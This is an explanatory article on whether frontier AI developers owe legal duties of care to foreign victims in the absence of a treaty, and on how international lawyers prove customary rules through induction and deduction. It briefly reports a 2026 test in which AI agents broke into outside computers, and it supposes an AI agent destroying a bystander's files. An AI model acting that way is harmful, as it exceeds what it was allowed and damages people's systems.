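# Legal duties of care for frontier AI developers without a treaty

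## What is a duty of care, and who could owe one when no treaty applies?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone else. A driver owes one to other people on the road, and a company, which the law treats as a person, can owe one too. Duties of care are part of the law of negligence, the branch of national law that lets people claim compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty, that the defendant fell short of the standard of care (how much care the duty demanded in the circumstances), and that this caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. If there was no duty, the claim fails however careless the defendant was.

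A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as OpenAI does. The group changes as the technology advances, and lawmakers who need a fixed threshold tend to base it on computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, suggests a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 for a future treaty, together with proof that the model's abilities go well beyond those of earlier models. He says that only a handful of actors, in the United States, China and Europe, have the energy, computing power, data, talent and capital to build such models. Because people use these models nearly everywhere, most of those whom one could harm live outside the developer's home state, the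 state under whose jurisdiction it works.

### Smoke across a border

Suppose a factory in one country, Northland, sends smoke over the border into Southland, where it kills a farmer's apple trees.

Southland may have a complaint against Northland. States owe one another a prevention duty: each must use due diligence to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. Due diligence is a standard of conduct. Northland has to do what can reasonably be expected of it, such as licensing the factory, limiting its smoke and sending inspectors. It does not have to guarantee clean air in Southland, and if it did everything reasonable and the smoke came anyway, it has broken no rule. (Business lawyers use the same phrase for the checks a buyer makes before a purchase, which is a different thing.)

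The farmer sues the company in a national court, in either Northland or Southland, for the value of her trees. The judge will consider whether the company owed her a duty and whether a careful operator would have fitted better filters.

The farmer can win and Southland lose if Northland inspected diligently but the factory manager switched the filters off at night. The reverse can happen if Northland had no smoke law but the company used the best filters on the market. The company's carelessness also doesn't count as Northland's own act just because the factory is on its soil. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) sets out the general rules on this point, which the UN's International Law Commission drew up in 2001. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, of bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental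 authority, and of private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. An ordinary private factory fits none of these descriptions, and neither does a company that sells an AI model to the public.

As with the factory, the two questions about a frontier AI developer are what its home state owes to other states and what the developer owes to the people it may harm.

### Where unwritten international law comes from

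Any search for the home state's duty starts with Article 38(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. The article lists what the Court applies:

- treaties, which bind the states that have joined them;
- customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law;
- general principles of law, such as a principle common to the world's legal systems;
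- judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars, as aids to finding the rules and not as a source of new ones.

The list formally applies to only one court, but lawyers everywhere use it as the standard list of legal sources. Treaties come first on it, and the remaining entries show where to look when no treaty applies.

A rule of customary international law needs both state practice (what states do, say and refrain from doing) and *opinio juris* (their acceptance that the law requires or permits the practice). Governments nearly always send condolences when a foreign head of state dies, but none of them thinks the law compels it, so the practice has not created a customary rule.

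Since no legislature wrote down the rules of customary international law (CIL), lawyers have to infer them. They can do this by induction, which *The Application of Logic and Reason in CIL Identification and Interpretation* describes as drawing inferences from examples. A lawyer who found that most states limit cross-border smoke, and say the law requires them to, could infer a rule that states must limit it. If enough states behaved differently, that would cast doubt on the rule.

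Deduction means inferring a specific rule from a broader rule or principle that lawyers already accept. If every state must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to its neighbours, then a state with smelters on its border must take reasonable steps to control them. The conclusion depends on the premise, so opponents will usually dispute the premise.

The chapter *Eureka! On Courts' Discretion in 'Ascertaining' Rules of Customary International Law* (2022) presents induction and deduction as the typical frame for determining custom. Talmon (2014), in *Determining Customary International Law*, points out that the International Court of Justice has hardly ever stated its method for establishing that a customary rule exists or what it contains. Two competent lawyers can therefore read the same record and disagree about whether it establishes a rule. National judges face a similar choice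 when asked to recognise a new duty of care, since they can generalise from decided cases or deduce the duty from a principle.

### What the treaties leave out

No treaty in force specifies how much care a frontier AI developer owes to people outside its home state, or how closely that state must supervise the developer to protect them. But human rights treaties still bind the states that joined them, whatever technology is involved, and some legislatures have passed AI statutes.

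The closest existing treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It covers activities at any stage of an AI system's life that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, including frontier AI developers, the party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the Convention's purpose. It can apply the Convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which.

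The Convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and then a waiting period of a little over three months. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). When Albania signed a month later, there were 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database still listed no other ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed, but this does not yet commit them to carrying out the treaty. China has not signed.

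The treaty's entry into force would do little for a person abroad whom a developer harms, because its obligations fall on states. Stoyanova compares the published drafts and finds that those of June 2022 and early 2023 referred to "AI providers" and "AI users" and applied to both public and private actors. The July 2023 draft dropped this direct regulation of companies, along with most of the specific rights of "AI subjects", such as access to records and human review. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report still gives compliance by public and private actors as the aim. But Stoyanova notes that, under the same report, a government can meet its obligation regarding private actors without new legislation, even through voluntary measures.

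The record is too thin to treat that retreat as evidence that states reject a legal duty on developers. The negotiators met in private, and when Stoyanova asked for the preparatory papers, the secretariat replied that the positions of individual states were not open to the public. The official documents don't show which government wanted the change, or whether its reasons were legal or political.

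The few declarations by parties and signatories so far differ a good deal. Norway will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act for companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the European Union. On its face, that commitment concerns the European market, and it is hard to see how someone in Kenya who was injured by a European model could use it.

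Article 16 comes closest to a standard of care. It requires each party to adopt measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems, in proportion to how severe and probable the effects are, with testing before first use where appropriate. A judge looking for a benchmark for careful development might well borrow from it. But it directs governments to adopt measures and does not give an injured person a claim for damages against a company. It also addresses risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a foreign firm's cost of repairing its servers does not fit easily under any of those. Article 14 does require remedies for human rights violations, but only as far as a state's international obligations already require them and its domestic legal system allows.

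Some of what frontier AI developers do falls outside the Convention. It excludes national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Two parties could disagree about whether that exception covers a test in which AI agents break into outside computers, as happened in 2026. If they did, the Convention would require them to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and neither could insist on going to court.

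Article 21 of the Convention preserves related rights and obligations under national law and other treaties, and Article 22 leaves each party free to give wider protection. A national court that recognised a developer's duty of care would therefore not contradict the Convention.

Stauffacher proposes a new treaty whose binding core would cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Lawyers call a proposal like this *lex ferenda*, meaning law as someone thinks it should be, so nobody can sue on it.

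### Two places to look for a duty

States may already have an unwritten duty to regulate frontier AI developers. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to act against the possibility that AI causes human extinction. They base this duty on the human right to life together with the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty about a serious threat is no reason to put off preventive measures. They add that neither the EU's AI Act nor the Framework Convention deals directly with the risk of extinction.

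Duties on states to control private parties are not unusual. Stoyanova observes that the European Convention on Human Rights can already reach private actors indirectly, through obligations on governments. The argument for such a duty over AI is less secure because it depends on the legal standing of the precautionary principle, whose exact contours Druzin and colleagues acknowledge are still debated. The argument also concerns extinction, so a state could accept it fully and do nothing about smaller harms. If the duty exists, the home state owes it, and it would affect a developer only through any rules that state then made.

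The other possibility is that the developer itself could owe a duty under national negligence law, which doesn't depend on an international agreement. A court would have to decide whether the developer owes a duty of care to a stranger in another country. Such a duty matters most for people who never chose to use the system. A paying customer may be able to sue under her contract with the developer, but a bystander whose files an AI agent destroys has no contract, so negligence may be her best private claim. The weakness of this route is that courts in each jurisdiction decide the question separately, and a judgment in California does not bind a judge in Nairobi, or even one in Texas.

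### Who could sue, where, and for what

If the home state has a duty and breaches it, the claimant is another state, which can demand that the home state stop the breach and repair the damage, including by paying compensation. Getting a ruling is harder, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts that jurisdiction in general. A claim against either would more likely end in negotiation, or in arbitration that both sides agreed to.

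If the developer has a duty, the injured person can sue it herself for her injuries or damaged property, in the courts of the developer's home state or perhaps where the harm occurred. Public officials have brought some of the lawsuits that developers now face. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general filed separate suits alleging that OpenAI had misled consumers about the safety of ChatGPT, and Texas filed a similar one nine days later. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) lists them among consumer protection claims, all undecided as of late November. Because these cases concern what the company told its customers, they offer little to a foreigner who never read OpenAI's publicity. The same round-up reports that the Law Commission of England and Wales is consulting on whether to treat AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection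 Act 1987. That would let some claimants win by proving a defect, without proving carelessness, but the proposal covers only one jurisdiction and the consultation runs until January 2027.

AI already harms people across borders. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* gives the example of cancer-detection algorithms that were trained on patients in rich countries and misdiagnose patients across the Global South. These are not frontier models, but a patient misdiagnosed by a frontier model would be in the same position. If negligence law gives her a claim against the developer, she can decide whether to bring it and keep any damages. If the only duty is between states, her government decides whether to complain, and it may care more about its other business with the developer's home state.

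## How do lawyers prove a customary rule from what states do?

Before Southland's government can complain that Northland broke an unwritten rule, its lawyers have to prove that the rule exists. They usually do this by induction, inferring the rule from what states do. In the *Gulf of Maine* case (1984), a dispute between Canada and the United States over a sea boundary, a chamber of the International Court of Justice said that lawyers test a customary rule by examining extensive and convincing practice, "not by deduction from preconceived ideas".

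The fullest guide to the method is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), which contains 16 short statements and an explanation of each. The conclusions are not a treaty, but the Commission presents them as the approach that states and international courts already follow. According to United Nations records, the General Assembly's legal committee adopted a resolution on them without a vote. The conclusions' main requirement is separate evidence for state practice and for *opinio juris*, and the Commission calls a legal belief without practice "mere aspiration".

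### What counts as practice, and whose

Suppose Southland claims that every state must send its neighbours the smoke readings from factories near the border. Its lawyers could collect statutes that order factories to share readings, letters between governments that request or enclose them, court judgments, and speeches at international meetings. The International Law Commission counts words as well as physical acts, since a diplomatic protest consists only of words, though some scholars used to argue that only physical acts should count. The Commission does not automatically give one form of practice more weight than another. Other states must know about the practice, so a secret arrangement between Northland and another neighbour proves nothing until other states learn of it.

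Any branch of government can contribute to state practice. A national government usually carries more weight than a province, and a higher court more than a lower one. The practice of an international organisation sometimes counts, most clearly where its members have given it their own powers, as EU states have in some fields. Companies' conduct does not count. If every smelter operator in the world volunteered its readings, Southland would still have no state practice to cite, though it might have some once governments endorsed or reacted to the disclosures.

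States also contradict themselves. In Germany's case against Italy, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2012, Italy relied on a Greek Supreme Court judgment that denied foreign states immunity for their armed forces' wartime acts. But another senior Greek court had disagreed, the Greek government had refused to enforce the judgment, and the Supreme Court later took a different position. The International Court considered the Greek record as a whole and concluded that it contradicted Italy's argument.

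The Commission asks for practice that is widespread, representative and consistent, but it sets no minimum number of states. How much practice is needed depends on how often the occasion for it arises. All states exchange diplomats, so a rule about embassies needs broad support, while a rule about something few states ever do can rest on fewer examples. The examples must also resemble the case at issue. A rule can survive some disagreement, but not if states are divided over it. In the *Fisheries* case (1951), the International Court of Justice refused to recognise a ten-mile limit on the lines that states draw across the mouths of bays, because some states used that limit and others used a different one.

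### Why did they do it?

Southland's lawyers then need evidence of why states share their readings. The clearest evidence is a public statement that international law requires states to share them. A government might make one in a court pleading, or in a protest that calls another state's conduct unlawful. A statute is weaker evidence, because parliaments mostly legislate for political reasons, but it is stronger if the government explained at the time that it was carrying out an international obligation. The International Law Commission also gives more weight to practice that disadvantages the state. A government that hands over readings that expose it to a claim probably believes the law requires it to do so.

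If ten states share readings because a treaty requires them to, they have shown only that they keep their treaties. A state that follows the treaty without having joined it is better evidence of a customary rule, as long as nothing else explains its behaviour. A treaty may also write down a customary rule that already exists, settle one that was still emerging, or prompt enough later practice to create a new one.

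One document can be evidence of both state practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires the practice. An example is a judgment that orders a factory to share its readings and cites international law as the reason. The lawyer still has to look for evidence of each separately, so that she doesn't treat the practice itself as proof of what states believe.

### When silence counts

Many states will have done nothing about smoke readings. Inaction counts as practice only if it was deliberate, and the reason for it also matters. In the *Lotus* case (1927), France argued that only a ship's own state could prosecute its crew for a collision on the high seas, and pointed out that other states had rarely brought such prosecutions. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's Court, answered that this would show a custom only if those states had held back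 because they felt they had a duty to do so.

Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, a state's failure to protest at another state's conduct can be evidence of *opinio juris* if two conditions are met. The situation must have called for a reaction, usually because the conduct affected the silent state's interests. The silent state must also have been able to react, meaning it knew about the conduct and had enough time and capacity to respond. If Northland secretly falsifies its readings and Southland never finds out, Southland's silence is not evidence of *opinio juris*.

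A government that dislikes an emerging rule therefore has good reason to object. If it objects clearly while the rule is forming, tells other states, and keeps objecting, it becomes a persistent objector and the rule does not bind it. A state that starts to object after the rule has formed gets no exemption. If many states object early, the rule never forms. The Commission leaves open how the exemption fits with peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, that no state may set aside.

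### Fifteen boundaries and no rule

The International Court of Justice's February 1969 judgment in the *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* shows how demanding the method can be. West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands about how to divide the continental shelf, the seabed that continues a country's land territory under the sea. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted equidistance lines, on which every point is equally far from the nearest points on the two coasts. Because Germany's coast curves inward between theirs, the two lines would have converged in front of it and left Germany a small share.

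Article 6 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf required states to use equidistance if they could not agree on a boundary and no special circumstances justified a different one. West Germany had signed the Convention but not ratified it, so its neighbours had to show that equidistance was a customary rule to hold it to that method.

In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that equidistance followed from the very idea of a continental shelf, which the International Court of Justice rejected. They also argued that the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf had turned an emerging custom into a settled one. The Court rejected this too, citing the drafting history. The International Law Commission had considered several methods and hesitated for years, and it adopted equidistance only after a committee of hydrographers recommended it in 1953.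 The Court supposed that the hydrographers had been thinking of convenience and map-making rather than law. The Convention also let states opt out of Article 6, which contained the equidistance rule, but not out of its first three articles, which suggests that the drafters did not think equidistance already bound everyone.

That left the argument that a custom had grown up since 1958. Denmark and the Netherlands cited some fifteen cases in which states had drawn equidistance boundaries or planned to. Most were agreements and a few were unilateral. Four were in the North Sea itself. The Court gave several reasons for discounting them:

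- More than half of the states concerned belonged to the Convention or soon joined it, so they were presumably just applying the treaty.
- Nobody had shown why the other states chose equidistance. There were practical reasons to use it, and the Court saw "not a shred of evidence" that they believed the law required it.
- Nearly all the boundaries ran between states that face each other across water. Germany and its neighbours sit side by side on one coast, where equidistance can produce much more lopsided results.
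- Only one of the situations involved a similar bend in the coast, and the states there had not finished drawing their boundaries.

The fifteen examples were also a very small share of the boundaries that the world's coastal states might need. The International Court of Justice said that even many more examples from states outside the Convention would not prove a customary rule without evidence that those states felt legally bound.

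The Court rejected the customary rule by 11 votes to 6, according to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, a summary in the UN refugee agency's online library. It told the three countries to negotiate boundaries on equitable principles instead. It based this rule on President Truman's 1945 proclamation about the American shelf, similar proclamations by other states, and the Commission's debates. It did not count the boundaries states had drawn on equitable principles or ask why states had drawn them that way. Denmark and the Netherlands could fairly complain that the Court had required more proof for their rule than for the one that replaced it.

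Judge Manfred Lachs, dissenting from the International Court of Justice's judgment, thought they had proved their case. He pointed out that 39 states had joined the Convention and that only about 70 were exploring or exploiting a continental shelf, and he said the parties included most of those 70. At least five of the parties had no coast, so on his own figures the share was closer to half. He also thought that how often states had followed a rule was a poor test for boundaries, since two neighbours normally draw theirs only once.

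Lachs's better argument concerned *opinio juris*. The first states to follow a practice cannot be obeying a customary rule, because there isn't one yet. If every state must have felt bound from the start, no new custom can form. He would therefore have treated a general practice as evidence of acceptance unless the other side could disprove it. The problem is real, but under his solution, states that did something only because it was useful would help create an obligation. In its 2018 conclusions, the Commission agreed with the majority that lawyers cannot infer acceptance from practice alone.

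### Broken rules and UN votes

Some customary rules remain binding even when states often act against them. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for attacking its territory and supporting armed rebels against its government. The Court could not apply the UN Charter because of a condition the United States had attached when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so it had to decide the case under customary rules on force and intervention. The two governments largely agreed on what those rules were, but the Court said that their agreement was not enough and that it had to check the practice of states generally (International Court of Justice, 1986).

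Even though states use force fairly often, the International Court of Justice found it enough that they generally followed the ban on force and treated departures as breaches. A government that sends in troops and pleads self-defence supports the ban, because it is claiming an exception that the ban already contains. The Court reasoned the same way about intervention. American officials had sometimes justified interventions by pointing to a country's ideology or weapons, but the Court read these justifications as statements of policy, since the United States had not claimed a new legal right to intervene.

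This makes a customary rule hard to displace once it exists, because both obeying it and making excuses for breaking it count as evidence for it. The Court said the rule could still change if states openly claimed a new right and other states shared their view. Because states make excuses only for breaking rules they already know about, the reasoning helps much less with proving that a rule exists in the first place.

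*Nicaragua* is also the leading case on UN General Assembly resolutions, which do not generally bind states. The International Court of Justice held that lawyers may infer *opinio juris*, "with all due caution", from the attitude of states towards certain resolutions. It relied heavily on resolution 2625, the 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states. The Court reasoned that a state that consents to such a text may be accepting its rules as law.

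The International Court of Justice's own example shows why it needed to be cautious, because it relied heavily on the absence of a disclaimer. The United States had voted for an earlier resolution on non-intervention, number 2131, while describing it as "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". The Court answered that the 1970 declaration repeated the essentials of that resolution and that the United States made no similar statement about the declaration.

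The American scholar Anthony D'Amato objected in a 1987 article, "Trashing Customary International Law", that the judges had started from resolutions and shown hardly any practice to match. He had a point, because the Court said that "established and substantial practice" backed the principle of non-intervention but listed none in that passage. The Commission has since been stricter. It tells lawyers to look at a resolution's wording, the votes and governments' explanations of their votes, and it will not accept a resolution as evidence of a rule if practice is absent or inconsistent.

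### When the field is new

New technologies give lawyers little practice to work with, and all of it is recent. But in *North Sea*, where the Convention had been in force for less than five years, the International Court of Justice said that a short period could be enough for a customary rule to form if the practice was "both extensive and virtually uniform" and showed that states recognised an obligation. Lachs gave outer space as an example. The first satellites passed over other countries without permission, no government protested, and freedom of movement in space quickly became law.

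The objection to recognizing custom that forms quickly is that governments need time to notice what others are doing, find out how it affects them, and complain. When events move fast, a government's silence may mean only that its foreign ministry has not caught up. This matters less for satellites, whose launches were hard to miss, than it would for an activity that goes on inside private buildings.

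Lawyers can also look more closely at the states most affected by a rule. The Court in *North Sea* wanted to see the practice of states "whose interests are specially affected". The International Law Commission explains that it would make no sense to identify a rule about navigation without looking at coastal states and the states where ships are registered. This approach could give powerful states a bigger say, because they own most of the ships and rockets, but the Commission answers that the term does not refer to power. Its example of foreign investment includes the countries that receive the money as well as those that send it. The Commission does not explain how to weigh a few states that carry on an activity against the many exposed to it.

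Bin Cheng, a specialist in space law, went much further in 1965. Only a few countries had launched anything into space, but the General Assembly had unanimously adopted resolutions on how states should behave there. Cheng asked whether these could amount to "instant" customary law. In his view, *opinio juris* was the only essential element of custom and practice was one way to prove it, so a rule could exist as soon as states clearly agreed that it bound them.

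The Commission rejects instant custom, insisting that some time must pass and that a resolution cannot create custom on its own. A country without rockets also gives up very little by voting to limit them, so we can infer little from its vote about what it would do if it had some. Lachs's satellite example is not a case of instant custom either, because he relied on actual launches and failures to protest.

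Frederic Kirgis offered a compromise in "Custom on a Sliding Scale" (1987), a response to *Nicaragua*. He argued that lawyers need little separate proof of *opinio juris* where practice is frequent and consistent. As practice becomes scarcer, they need stronger proof that states accept the rule, and very clear acceptance can make up for hardly any practice. How readily judges let one make up for the other depends on what is at stake and how reasonable the rule seems.

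Kirgis's approach describes *Nicaragua* well, but it has problems as a method. There is no unit for measuring *opinio juris* against practice, and a judge who thinks a rule reasonable can ask for less evidence of it. The International Law Commission says that neither states nor courts have adopted theories that favour one element over the other. The Commission does accept fewer examples of practice when states have had few occasions to act. Kirgis would also accept strong statements in place of conduct when states had many chances to act and didn't, which is much harder to defend.

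### Do courts really generalise?

Some critics doubt that this is really induction. Researchers who generalise from a sample normally draw it at random and decide beforehand how much evidence they need. Courts instead choose states that are specially affected or that come from different regions, and the International Court of Justice has never set a clear standard of proof for custom. Strictly speaking, a single counterexample should also defeat a generalisation, yet the Court accepted many in *Nicaragua*.

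Defenders of the method reply that representativeness matters more than randomness. There are fewer than 200 states, and they differ so greatly in what they do that a random draw of twenty could easily miss every state with a stake in the North Sea. Lachs checked that the Convention's parties came from every continent and from different political and legal systems. The point about counterexamples is weaker still. One use of force would refute the claim that states never use force, but not the claim that they accept a rule against it, because people often break rules they accept.

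The missing standard of proof is a more serious problem. A court that never says how much practice it needs can stop looking when it has found what it wants. *Secret Custom or the Impact of Judicial Deliberations (2022)*, by a former legal officer at the Court, argues that judges sometimes do survey the practice, but that the survey drops out as they negotiate a text most of them can sign. Ten of the thirteen people who answered its questionnaire agreed that collective drafting encourages shorter reasoning without induction. That is a small sample, and a government cannot check a survey that stays in the judges' files.

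### A checklist

For any alleged customary rule, including one about frontier AI, a lawyer can ask:

1. What exactly would the rule require, and do the examples concern the same kind of conduct?
2. Which states have acted, through which branches of government, and did other states know?
3. Do they include both the states that carry on the activity and those exposed to its effects, across different regions?
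4. How uniform is the practice, and do states treat departures from it as breaches?
5. Have governments said that international law requires it, or would a treaty, domestic politics or convenience explain it just as well?
6. Where states kept silent, did they know enough, and have enough time and reason, to object?
7. Which states have objected, how early, and have they kept it up?

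## When do courts deduce a rule instead of counting practice?

Southland's lawyers might work through that checklist and find only four governments that share smoke readings with their neighbours. They would then have to drop the claim or argue from a broader rule that states already accept. They could say that every state must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to its neighbours, and that Northland must therefore hand over the readings, because Southland can't protect its orchards without knowing what is in the smoke. This argument is a deduction, so it doesn't depend on how many governments share readings today.

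The International Court of Justice deduces customary rules more often than the warning in *Gulf of Maine* suggests. In a 2015 study in the *European Journal of International Law*, Talmon found that the Court uses both induction and deduction, but usually simply asserts that a customary rule exists.

### Three kinds of deduction

A deduction has two premises and a conclusion. Lando (2023) gives an example from the law of the sea in *The Limits of Deduction in the Identification of Customary International Law*. Every coastal state may claim a territorial sea, the strip of water it governs, up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. Italy is a coastal state, so it may claim up to 12 nautical miles. The logic is just as good if we replace Italy with Mongolia, but the conclusion is false because Mongolia has no coast. A lawyer therefore has to check both that the conclusion follows from the premises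 and that the premises are true. A premise that states a legal rule is true only if that rule is in force.

Talmon sorts the Court's deductions by their starting point. Normative deduction starts from an established rule. In *Nicaragua*, the Court called the rule against intervening in other states' affairs "a corollary of the principle of the sovereign equality of States". The argument is that customary law makes states sovereign and equal, and they would not be if one could dictate another's internal affairs, so customary law must forbid intervention. The Court had already reasoned from broad principles in *Corfu Channel* (1949), when it held that Albania should have warned ships about mines.

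In analogical deduction, a court takes the reason behind a rule made for one situation and extends it to another, because of what Talmon calls a "common cause or link between the two situations". In 1985, for example, the Court had to divide the continental shelf between Libya and Malta. States had by then accepted the exclusive economic zone, in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. Both the zone and the continental shelf include the seabed. Because distance from the coast set the zone's outer limit, the Court concluded that distance must now apply to the shelf as well.

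In functional deduction, courts infer the legal powers or protections that a person or organisation needs to do its job. Talmon cites the Court's 1949 opinion that the United Nations could claim compensation for injuries to its staff. But Lando points out that nobody had asked the Court to identify a customary rule. The *Arrest Warrant* case is a better example, because the Court did announce a customary rule there.

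### A foreign minister's immunity

In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity. Congo sued Belgium at the International Court of Justice. It argued that a serving foreign minister has complete immunity from criminal prosecution in other countries, a point that no treaty settled.

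The Court's 2002 judgment began with what foreign ministers do. They represent their state in negotiations, must be free to travel whenever needed, and must stay in contact with their government and its embassies. Letting other countries arrest a visiting minister would interfere with this work. The Court concluded that under customary law a foreign minister "enjoys full immunity from criminal jurisdiction" abroad while in office. According to Lando, Congo had submitted no state practice to support this rule, while Belgium had submitted treaties, statutes and national judgments against it. The Court cited none of Belgium's material in establishing the immunity.

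The Court did turn to practice when Belgium argued that the immunity has an exception for war crimes and crimes against humanity. It said it had examined national legislation and the few relevant judgments of higher courts and could find no such exception. The Court therefore deduced Congo's rule by reasoning about the office but required Belgium to prove its exception from state practice, which gave Congo a large advantage.

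Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert, whom Belgium had appointed for the case, dissented. She criticised the Court for treating foreign ministers like heads of state, whose immunity is much less controversial. Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal had a similar objection.

Lando also finds a gap in the Court's logic. Even if ministers need some immunity to do their jobs effectively, the word "effectively" doesn't specify how much. A minister prosecuted for an offence that carries no prison sentence could still travel to summits. The Court's conclusion that ministers have full immunity depends on the further premise that any criminal prosecution would interfere with their work, which the Court didn't prove.

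Lando's more serious objection is that a good reason for having a rule does not show that states have accepted it as custom. States might agree that foreign ministers need protection and leave the details to treaties or courtesy. The same objection applies to the smoke readings. Southland may badly need them, but its need is not evidence that states have agreed to provide them.

### When judges turn to deduction

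Talmon identifies four situations in which induction will not work, which Lando summarises as follows:

- there is no state practice because the question is too new;
- the practice conflicts, or varies too much to support a conclusion;
- nobody can establish the *opinio juris* of states;
- the practice points one way and the *opinio juris* points the other.

In Talmon's account, deduction complements induction. It can strengthen a result the evidence already supports, or make up for evidence that is incomplete or inconclusive.

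If no state has ever faced a question, a judge who deduces an answer contradicts no state, but if states have faced it and answered it differently, deduction hides their disagreement. Lando thinks that a rigorous court with too little evidence would say that the customary rule doesn't exist. He argues that the availability of deduction lets judges start from the result they want and pick the form of reasoning that produces it.

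Other scholars are more charitable. Alberto Alvarez-Jiménez suggests that the Court may deduce rules so well established that nobody needs to see the evidence. This would explain some cases, but clearly not *Arrest Warrant*, which concerned a foreign minister's immunity. Anthea Roberts distinguishes rules that help states cooperate from moral rules, which set ideal standards and depend less on what states have done. But Lando observes that the rule deduced in *Arrest Warrant* protected a minister accused of war crimes. He also asks whose morality the judges should apply, since European governments once justified their colonies as a "sacred trust of civilization".

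The Court can also use both methods at once. In a 2019 advisory opinion, it considered Britain's decision in 1965 to separate the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius, then still a colony. It described a colony's right to keep its territory whole as a corollary of the right to self-determination, and added that state practice and *opinio juris* confirmed the right's customary status. This is much safer than the approach in *Arrest Warrant*, because the result doesn't depend on the deduction alone. But Lando argues that judges who already have a principle to rely on have less reason to examine the evidence thoroughly.

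### Assertion and other shortcuts

The Court sometimes asserts a rule without arguing from practice or principle. In a 2012 dispute between Nicaragua and Colombia, it needed a definition of the continental shelf that would bind Colombia, which had not joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Court said in one sentence that the Convention's basic definition was customary law.

The Court often does cite some support for a rule, such as the parties' agreement, a General Assembly resolution, one of its own earlier judgments or a text by the International Law Commission. Relying on these sources is reasonable if someone examined the practice at an earlier stage, but it can also be circular. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the Court drew on the Commission's draft articles when it accepted that customary law sometimes excuses a state that breaks an obligation out of necessity.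 When the Commission finished the articles in 2001, it cited the Court's judgment as authority in its commentary, so the two sources together are weaker evidence than they appear.

Omri Sender and Michael Wood, who was the Commission's rapporteur on customary law, rejected Talmon's third category, assertion. In a 2015 reply quoted in *Secret Custom* (2022), they called it "a way of drafting a judgment" rather than a method of finding rules. That is fair if the judges surveyed the practice and left it out of the text, but a reader can't tell from an assertion whether they did.

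*Induction, Assertion and the Limits of the Existing Methodologies*, a 2015 post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, suggests that the Court leaves the evidence out because hardly any rule would survive a strict test. With over 190 states, a critic can always ask for more examples or better proof of *opinio juris*, and close examination is more likely to weaken a rule than to confirm it. The Court would face this criticism each time it used induction to accept a rule, so it tends to use induction to reject rules and relies on its authority when it accepts them. The post describes this explanation as speculation. *North Sea* fits the pattern, and so does Germany's case against Italy, where the Court surveyed the practice in detail and rejected the exceptions Italy wanted.

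EJIL: Talk! also considers two remedies. The Court could insist on full induction, but it would then recognise fewer and fewer rules. It could instead relax the test along the lines of Judge Lachs's dissent in *North Sea*, but governments might object because a demanding test protects them from rules they haven't accepted.

Seven of the thirteen respondents to the questionnaire in *Secret Custom* thought a judge on the Court who liked the outcome of a draft would be less likely to challenge its method. When asked whether a judgment without induction probably meant that the judges couldn't agree to use it, seven said this was "somewhat likely" and six said it was not likely. Disagreement among the judges probably explains some assertions, but there must be other causes.

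One factor is what the parties argue. The Court seldom looks for practice that neither side has submitted, and eight of the thirteen respondents thought the Court was more likely to write out an analysis of practice if both sides had pleaded one. Lando therefore advises a government with strong evidence of practice to present it. A government with thin evidence should argue from principle to hide the weakness, he suggests, and its opponent should demand the evidence. A government that argues only from principle may therefore have looked for practice and found very little.

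### What the Commission allows

The International Law Commission's conclusion 2 requires both state practice and *opinio juris* for every customary rule. Its commentary contrasts this two-element test with "deductive" approaches that identify rules without such evidence. The Commission accepts a measure of "deduction as an aid", but lawyers should use it with caution and only while applying the test. They can use deduction to help weigh the evidence, but not to replace it.

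The commentary mentions two situations in particular where deduction may help. The first is when a specific rule operates against the background of a more general one, provided that the general rule itself comes from practice that states accept as law. The second is when several rules form an indivisible regime, meaning that they make sense only as a whole.

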